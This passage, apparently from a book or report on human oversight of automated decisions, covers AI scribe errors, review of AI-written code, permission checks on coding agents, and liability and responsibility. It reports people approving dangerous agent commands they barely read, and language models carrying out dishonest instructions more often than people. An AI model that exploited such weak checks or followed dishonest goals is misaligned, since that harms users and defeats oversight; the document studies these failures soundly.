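| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The omissions included a discussion of home safety and assisted living, and a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The physicians counted an omission when the draft lacked something they would have written themselves. They usually did this within a few hours of the visit but could count only what they still remembered, so the true figure may be higher.

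About 5.3% of the assessed drafts contained a serious error. Physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes in the vendor's logs unedited. If serious errors were equally common in unedited notes, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits. The real number would be lower if physicians left only good drafts unedited. This estimate doesn't include notes that someone edited without fixing the error.

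The tools have changed since 2024, but later tests still found problems. In Ontario, clinical and technical staff tested products from 20 vendors and found at least one issue with each, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Nine products (45%) fabricated content and six (30%) left documentation incomplete. These are shares of vendors, so they don't show how often notes are wrong. Will Falk, a consultant, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests were several years old and newer systems are better. Participants in the C.D. Howe discussion said the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

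In an American comparison described by HealthDay, raters who didn't know who or what had written each note scored 11 AI scribes below human note takers. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the five simulated visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks.

Scribes also have benefits. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where eye contact improved at once and documentation time fell by about 30% per visit. After a heart patient at the same clinic talked about an earlier cancer, the scribe drafted advice to continue chemotherapy, and the clinic caught the mistake.

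Clinicians make many corrections to AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that edits concerned clinical facts, such as orders, symptoms and prescriptions, far more often than style. Errors that clinicians missed would not appear among these edits.

According to CP24 (2026), Ontario's auditor found that the software did not require users to confirm that they had checked the notes, and recommended adding this requirement. A confirmation box would record who claimed to have checked. It probably wouldn't improve the checking, since the physicians in the simulation also approved every message they sent.

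### From insecure snippets to whole changes

Early experiments on AI and code tested assistants that suggested code to a programmer. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related tasks. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts this result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing in C made only 10% more security errors with an assistant.

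Both experiments are now out of date, because AI agents can write a complete change and submit it for review in what programmers call a pull request. Traditionally, another programmer reads the pull request, comments if something looks wrong, and approves it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's AI label.

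| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the added work seems to have been real. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and more of them added features or fixed bugs. Developers did not start using AI at random times, so the researchers are less sure how much of the increase AI caused. Their main estimate is that it raised output per developer by about 46%.

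The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 1,000 pull requests before, there were now 3,100. Human reviewers commented on about 650 of the 3,100, up from about 390 of the 1,000, so they were doing more careful work than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 110 to 990.

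When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers gave the AI-labelled pull requests attention when they got to them, but there were too many to keep up with.

### What a flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change after it has become part of the product, fell slightly at this company. The share that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

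These results are good evidence against a large, sudden increase in changes that visibly broke things. If human review had been stopping many such changes, cutting it should have caused a jump in reverts. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught these changes, or human reviewers had never caught many.

A revert requires somebody to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. A security hole that nobody has exploited causes no revert, and neither does a billing rule that overcharges a few customers who never complain.

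The revert rate can also stay flat while harm rises. In an invented example, 3% of changes are harmful and developers find and revert two thirds of them, so reverts equal 2% of all changes. If the harmful share doubles to 6% and developers find only a third, reverts still equal 2%, but the harmful changes left in the product rise from 1% to 4% of all changes. If the number of changes also grows from 1,000 to 3,100, the number of undetected harmful changes rises from 10 to 124.

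Even if the failure rate stays constant, failures increase as the number of changes grows. He and colleagues estimate that revert pull requests per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use, but they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. An organisation should therefore track both the number of incidents that affected users and the share of changes it reverted.

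### Review in public projects

The company was unusually keen on AI, but some of the same pattern appears in public code on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did happen. When people took part, they were often steering the agent instead of judging the code, so counting every human comment as oversight would overstate how much oversight took place.

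*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests people made with AI went through faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little ownership of the code. Ideally, these pull requests would get more scrutiny, since their contributors are probably the least likely to know what a change might break.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in projects that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

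Human review of AI code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. The extra work may depend on the project, since He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents also run commands, some of which could delete files or publish private code, and many agents ask for permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

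The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The human check added very little to the automated one. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, the testers stopped six. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have been asked to approve every command.

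Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and they were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own files were at risk might be more careful. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocked a harmless command.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people engage more with a plan than with one more command in a long series. A team could therefore have a person check the plan and the few commands that are hard to undo. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

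### The loss of Sleipner A

Structural engineers had to check computers' work long before language models existed. Sleipner A, a gas platform for the North Sea, had a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to fit the deck when a wall gave way. Water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. Nearby boats rescued everyone on board. The total loss was about $700 million.

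*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that a wall in the platform's base failed at a depth of about 65 metres, although it should have held until 105. The wall was one side of a small triangular space between the main cells, and this space filled with water. Collins and Vecchio had analysed the failure for the firm that designed the base.

The engineers had used software to check several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and pick out the critical ones to check by hand. But the software underestimated the shear (the force pushing the wall to slide past its supports) at the ends of this wall. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, the estimate was 47% too low. Another part of the design procedure overestimated how much shear the wall could take. As a result, the wall was not on the list for manual checking,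 and expensive formal quality assurance did not find the error either.

This was an omission error. The engineers did check the computer's work, but the computer had chosen what they would check.

### What a hand calculation would have caught

A rough estimate of the shear takes a few lines. NAFEMS (2016), an association for engineering simulation, set the wall as a challenge and recommended making such estimates by hand where possible. At a depth of 70 metres, the water pressure on the wall is about 700 kilonewtons per square metre. For round numbers, we can take the wall to span four metres between supports and consider a strip one metre high.

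total load = 700 × 4 = 2,800 kilonewtons

shear at each end = 2,800 / 2 = 1,400 kilonewtons

An analysis that was 47% too low would have given about 740. An engineer who saw both numbers would know that one of them was badly wrong.

Even that might not have saved the platform. The building-code formula for the wall's strength predicted that it would withstand 120 metres of water, well above the required 105. An engineer who worked out the right shear by hand and then used the same formula could have approved the wall. An independent check therefore has to test the method as well as the arithmetic. A cautious engineer might have added stirrups, the steel bars that tie a wall together through its thickness. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups higher up would have let the wall resist about 20 more metres of water.

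The designers of the replacement went back to the hand methods of 20 years earlier. They had designed the whole structure and built most of it before new computer results were ready. It was successfully joined to its deck in April 1993. The designers knew by then which wall had failed, so their success doesn't prove that hand methods would have caught the original error. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommended more teaching of basic structural mechanics and closer coordination between the preliminary design and the computer analysis.

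### Language models in hazard analysis

Some engineers now use language models to list what could go wrong with a system. A common method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst starts from the losses to prevent, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and works out which control actions would be unsafe. For an infusion pump, an unsafe action might be to keep delivering a drug after the nurse presses stop.

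*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software that uses language models for parts of this work. The paper reports that, in tests on real analyses by engineers and researchers, the models completed the tasks with high accuracy and saved time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools. The hazards it found include a report released with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

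Neither study measured which hazards engineers add to a model's list, or which ones they fail to think of after reading it. A model's high accuracy against an existing analysis doesn't show this either, because that analysis may have missed hazards too. A plausible list of 30 hazards may also feel complete, like the letter about the 80-year-old woman.

A team can roughly estimate how many hazards have been missed if an engineer writes her own list before seeing the model's. Suppose she lists 20 hazards, the model lists 30, and 15 appear on both. The model's list includes 15 of her 20, or 75%. If it also includes 75% of all the hazards, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. The two lists together contain 35, so about five are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the engineer and the model tend to list the same hazards, and it is meaningless if she read the model's list first.

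### A checking procedure

Before opening the draft, the reviewer should write down the harms that matter in the case. One or two lines may be enough. For the discharge letter, the doctor might write "unexplained fractures, is she safe at home?" For a change to a payment system, a programmer might write "could this charge someone twice, or show them another customer's data?" The reviewer then has something to look for that doesn't depend on what the tool included.

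Next, she compares the draft with its source in both directions. Looking up each of the draft's statements in the source catches invented content, while working from the source to the draft catches omissions. When time is short, a doctor could trace every drug and diagnosis in the draft back to the record, then go through the record's list of problems and recent results to check that the important ones appear in the draft.

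The part of a draft that could do the most harm needs an independent check. A doctor can recalculate a child's dose from the child's weight. A programmer can write a test from the original requirement without looking at the new code, and can log in as one customer and try to open another's account. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A structural engineer can choose a location in the design and estimate the force there by hand.

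None of the studies described here tested these steps together, and the steps only work if people have time for them. The organisation should therefore cap how much each person reviews. To set the cap, it can time careful reviews of cases with planted errors and check how many errors the reviewers find. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review.

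Suppose a careful review of a code change takes 20 minutes, and five reviewers each have two hours a day for reviews. They can review 30 changes a day, but the developers and their agents produce 60. If 24 of the 60 affect payments, personal data or access rights, the reviewers can check all 24, plus six chosen at random from the other 36. If they find a harmful change among those six, the team should review every change of that type from then on. If the reviewers can't keep up, the team should produce fewer changes.

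## Deciding who is responsible and giving them the means

When a harmful decision gets past a review, the person who signed it is usually the first to answer for it. That is fair only if she could have prevented the harm, meaning that she had the information to see that the tool might be wrong, enough time to use that information, and the authority to decide otherwise.

### Information, time and authority

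To pass the information test, a reviewer must see facts about the case that don't come from the tool and know what the tool did not check. The radiologist with the 80-year-old woman's film passes because the broken ribs are visible on it. An official who sees only a fraud score fails, however carefully he looks at it.

The time test is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an official has to approve 200 files in a seven-hour day.

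time per file = 7 × 60 / 200 = 2.1 minutes

Whether that is enough depends on the files, so a manager should time some careful readings. If each one takes eight minutes, the official can properly read about 52 files a day and will have to skim the rest or sign them unread.

The average also doesn't account for the time overrides take, which leaves the official less time to find other errors. Suppose each override takes 15 minutes, because he has to write a justification and reach a supervisor. Ten overrides take 150 minutes, which leaves 270 minutes for the other 190 files, or about 85 seconds each.

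Authority is harder to check, because the written rules nearly always allow an override. A better check is to find out what happened to the last five people who used one. If their supervisors reversed the decisions, or the overrides counted against them at appraisal, staff do not have that authority in practice. Robodebt's compliance officers were unable to stop the letters even though they could see the error.

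A reviewer who fails a test through no fault of her own still has some responsibility. She can tell her supervisor that she is signing files she has not read. If she does and nothing changes, most of the responsibility passes to whoever sets her workload.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims for payment. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who former employees said signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

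That comes to 100 hours of doctors' time. At 2.1 minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 10,500 hours, or about 36 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Each month, the directors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared such cases.

Nicholas van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, which can weaken bones. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

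Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it automatically approved correctly coded claims, and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. A spokesperson told Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with the account (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

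Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, but said the software only identified those that Cigna had a right to deny. He also said that reviewing each claim by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors, and that patients could still appeal.

Some of the denials were no doubt correct, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against Cigna repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but cites ProPublica as its source, so it adds no independent evidence. If the former employees are right, the doctors lacked the information and time they needed to judge the claims. The reporting doesn't show what would have happened to a doctor who refused to sign.

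The case shows how little a doctor's signature can mean, but it is not evidence about people's trust in AI, because the software was a fixed list. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these denials. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have gone unchallenged.

### Can there be harm with nobody to blame?

Philosophers have debated whether some machines leave nobody who can fairly be blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that they do. On his account, a person is responsible for an action only if he knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual how it will behave, which gives him control of it and therefore responsibility. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict.

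One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. When the software wrongly diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, he thinks nobody can justly be blamed, because the designers chose the safer kind of error. He considers having an expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the software was meant for places that have no expert.

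In decision support, a person always holds that position, so the gap should not arise. It can still arise if the person is an expert in name only, with two minutes for each file and no access to the facts.

Critics dispute the argument itself. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. A driver who knows he has epilepsy cannot control the car during a seizure, but he is responsible if he injures a cyclist, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, people who use an autonomous system can be responsible for the kinds of accident they should have foreseen. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility remains when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

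It also compares a soldier who fires a pistol at a target he has identified himself with one who orders a drone to fire after the drone has wrongly identified the target. The second soldier is still responsible, but most people would say less so, because the false information came from the machine. A radiologist who follows an AI tool's wrong mark on an X-ray is in a similar position, though she has the image in front of her.

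Daniel Tigard also denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope. John Danaher, by contrast, argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Some choices, such as who gets the last intensive-care bed, are tragic whatever one decides, and giving them to a machine could spare people the burden. But the family of the patient who did not get the bed would then have nobody to question.

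For someone introducing a tool today, the driver with epilepsy seems the better comparison. Automation bias and missed harms are well documented, so an employer can hardly claim they were unforeseeable. It is harder to decide who is responsible when several people foresaw them but only one signed the file.

### The person nearest the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) compares a human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a system over which she had little control, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish worries that people will blame the wrong person, whereas Matthias worried that nobody could be blamed.

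Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and switched off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a recurring pipe blockage for weeks instead of shutting the reactor down. Even so, a front-page headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error.

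The operators' actions made the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless. She objects to blaming only them, when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could see and do.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When she wrote, it was still unclear whether the safety driver would face charges. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was at fault, but they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers adequately and to guard against their complacency.

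### Does a human reviewer protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies. He found that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm to front-line staff.

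Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

His claim about what people can do is probably too strong as a general rule, since the Allegheny County screeners were less likely to follow their tool when its score was wrong. But many reviewers lack the information and authority those screeners had, so his demand for evidence still makes sense.

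There are two arguments for having a human decide, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that a person can catch errors before they do harm. A person can take account of a fact that no rule anticipated, which is also the usual argument for giving officials discretion. The second is that people need someone to appeal to who can listen, give reasons and change the outcome. In their JAMA essay, Emanuel and colleagues dispute only the first argument. Even if software diagnosed better without a doctor, a patient might still want a person to explain and reconsider the result.

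Different people can do the two jobs. If the official with 200 files a day turns down every claim and 5% of the claimants appeal, a colleague who hears only appeals gets ten a day and can spend 42 minutes on each, which easily passes the time test. But her work doesn't help the 190 people who don't appeal, so a good appeals process can't replace the safeguard.

The person hearing the appeal must also be willing to change the first decision. Van Terheyden succeeded only when someone outside the company looked at his case.

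### Accountable for what?

Managers often hope that staff will check a decision better if they know they will have to answer for it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with students doing simulated flight tasks using an imperfect automated aid. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors (missing problems the aid failed to flag) and commission errors (following the aid's wrong advice). Making students accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not reduce these errors.

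Imposing accountability on the professional pilots described earlier made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already feel accountable every day. Mosier and colleagues later reexamined the data and found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined both to check and to feel accountable.

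Together, the studies suggest that an employer should hold staff accountable for accuracy and measure it on a sample of cases. Counting files per hour makes staff accountable for speed instead. Requiring a second signature may not help much. In another experiment by Skitka's group, crews of two made automation errors about as often as people working alone.

Automation may also change people's sense of responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that decision support could erode accountability by weakening users' sense that they are the ones acting. A large set of experiments has since tested a related idea on people who give instructions to a machine.

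In 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) gave people a chance to cheat for money. In the basic task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

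Someone who sets a goal can get a dishonest result without asking for it. In further studies, where people gave written instructions to language models or to other people, the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly prohibiting the particular form of cheating reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

The participants were playing for small sums and delegating a task, not reviewing a tool's output. The results therefore apply more to the manager who configures a claims system than to the doctor who signs its denials. A manager who would never tell an employee to reject valid claims might still set software to reduce payments by 10%. The employer should record who chose the tool's goal and thresholds, and require that person to see a sample of the resulting decisions.

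### What jurors think of a doctor who disagreed

Fear of a lawsuit can affect how a clinician responds to a tool as much as the tool's display does. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and whose patients were then harmed. When the AI advised standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were judged more reasonable than those who rejected it. When it advised unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not judged more reasonable than those who accepted it.

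Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) tested the effect in radiology. Participants acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The miss was the same in each version, but the information about AI differed. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
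| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI added 17 percentage points to the radiologist's risk in the first case and 14 in the second. The small differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant, so an AI that made the same mistake offered little protection. When jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the 73% in the brain-bleed case fell to about 49%, but the effect was much smaller in the cancer case.

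In a later experiment by the same group, about 75% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. About 53% did so when she had read it both before and after seeing the result. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient.

These were short written cases without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or deliberation. Many real claims settle before a jury hears them. The findings also come from the United States, where juries commonly decide such cases.

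### Agreeing, or ordering another scan

A radiologist who knows about these results can avoid being the doctor who ignored the software by accepting its finding, or by ordering another test and letting someone or something else settle the matter. If the finding is a false alarm, accepting it is a commission error.

Suppose the software marks a spot that a doctor is nearly sure is harmless, and one in 200 such marks turns out to be disease. If she orders another scan for every patient with such a mark, she sends 199 people for an unnecessary scan for each case she finds. That could be worthwhile for a brain bleed but wasteful for a slow-growing nodule. Her legal risk pushes her to order the scan in both cases, because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary one.

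Courts also see a biased selection of overrides. When a doctor correctly rejects a false alarm, nobody is harmed, so there is no case. Jurors see only the overrides that went wrong, and they may come to think that disagreeing with the tool is reckless.

Lam argues in *Automation Bias and the Future of Clinical Responsibility* that current liability rules reward defensive reliance on AI, and proposes a test of "reasonable reliance". This test would protect a doctor who overrides a tool for a clinical reason she can explain, but leave a doctor who follows a tool blindly responsible for foreseeable harm. The essay presents no data, but the mock-jury results fit its account of current liability rules. Without waiting for the law to change, an employer can promise in writing to support reasoned overrides, keep the tool's measured false-alarm rate on file, and save the opinion each doctor recorded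 before seeing the output.

### European law

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer and the organisation that uses the tool. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

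Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. The two articles cover information and authority fairly directly, but neither sets a minimum time per case. Even so, an organisation that allows two minutes for a file that needs eight would struggle to call its oversight effective or its support adequate.

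These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include many decisions about public benefits, hiring and credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include many medical devices. An organisation that buys a tool now may well still be using it then, so it makes sense to put the duties into the contract.

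Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

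European data-protection authorities state in their guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee merely sign each decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The European Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the company with the information about how the score was calculated could avoid Article 22 because it had not made the loan decision, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

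The court did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. An office whose staff regularly reject a score after reading the file is probably in a different position, but one whose staff approve 199 of 200 outputs should take legal advice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so the current text is worth checking.

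People harmed by faulty software will soon have another way to seek compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will allow an injured patient to claim for a defective product without proving that the developer was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help somebody wrongly refused a benefit.

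### American law

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Its January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, explains the four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

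The chest X-ray software fails the first condition, so it counts as a device. The guidance also treats software for urgent, critical decisions as failing the last condition, because the professional may not have time for an independent review. But the FDA now generally does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

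The last condition resembles the information test, and the guidance takes time into account for urgent decisions. But the FDA looks at what the developer designed the software for, so a hospital can still buy a tool with clear explanations and then give doctors ten seconds to read them. The guidance is also not binding, and it does not settle who pays when a patient is harmed.

State law may deal with that part of the problem. Since January 2025, California has allowed insurers to deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional makes the decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A doctor who signed such denials in batches without opening the files would not meet that standard.

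Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that even with the AI Act, the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution is still unresolved. Organisations therefore have to settle much of it in their own contracts and procedures.

### Dividing the work among four parties

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to three sources: users, technical design and organisations. For dividing responsibility, it helps to split the organisation in two, since the executive who sets the budget may never see the queue that the supervisor sees every morning. One possible division is this:

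| Party | What it must do | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | State error rates for each harm and what the tool does not check; show the basis for each output; announce changes | Defects, and claims the tool does not live up to |
| Employer | Test the tool on its own cases; fund enough review time; put the power to override in writing | Choosing the tool, its goals and the workload |
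| Supervisor | Track time per case and a sample of outcomes; back reasoned overrides; pause the tool after a serious warning | Carrying on after learning that reviews are failing |
| User | Examine the case; record reasons when the stakes are high; report when proper checking is impossible | Her own judgement, where she had the information, time and authority |

The contract should require the developer to disclose the tool's error rates, because the employer can't pass on information it doesn't have. The employer should name the person in each role before the tool goes live, when unfilled roles are easier to notice than after an accident.

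We can test this division of responsibility on the 80-year-old woman's X-ray. If the radiologist had four minutes, a clear image and no pressure to agree with the software, and still overlooked the fractures, she is responsible for the miss. If the hospital had cut her time to 20 seconds a film because the software was so good, the hospital is responsible. If she had warned her supervisor that she could no longer look at the bones, and he told her to keep up, he shares the responsibility. The developer is responsible if it claimed in its brochure that the software checks for fractures.

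More than one of them may be at fault, and one person's fault does not excuse another's. A hospital that gave her 20 seconds is still at fault, even if a more careful colleague might have seen the fractures anyway.

An organisation that can't afford to give reviewers the means to check decisions properly should stop presenting their signatures as a review. Its denial letters could state that software made the decision, that no person has read the file, and that the recipient can call a named office to have someone read it. In Europe, the organisation would first need a legal basis for automated decisions, which it may not have. In that case, it will have to pay for proper reviews or make fewer decisions with the tool.

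## Keeping the skill to notice unaided

A radiologist who can't recognise rib fractures will miss the 80-year-old woman's, even with enough time, a clear image and the authority to disagree with the hospital's software. People who use a tool every day get less practice at working without it, and newcomers may get hardly any.

### Lost, never learned or learned wrongly

Deskilling means losing a skill. Never-skilling means failing to acquire it because a tool did that part of the work during training, and mis-skilling means learning it wrongly, for example by treating the tool's mistakes as correct answers.

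Mis-skilling can happen to a careful trainee. Suppose software marks 60 of 100 old rib fractures, and a trainee spots 80% of the fractures whether or not the software marks them. She will find 32 of the 40 unmarked ones. If she checks her answers against the software, those 32 correct findings will look like mistakes, and she may learn to ignore faint fractures.

If an outage or a cancelled contract makes the tool unavailable, deskilling and never-skilling cause much the same trouble on the first day, though someone who once had the skill probably recovers faster. If the tool is available but wrong, the person has to catch the error by examining the case. A mis-skilled person is least able to do this, because she makes the same error and takes the tool's matching answer as confirmation.

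Supervising a tool means setting its thresholds, judging its upgrades and teaching newcomers when to doubt it. Only a few people need to be able to do this, but they need to understand the task deeply. The main danger here is never-skilling, where newcomers who rely on the tool never learn to do the task themselves. It takes years to show because the experts who learned without the tool are still at work. The same may be true of recognising that somebody's welfare is at stake, which Vallor feared newcomers might never learn to do.

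### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

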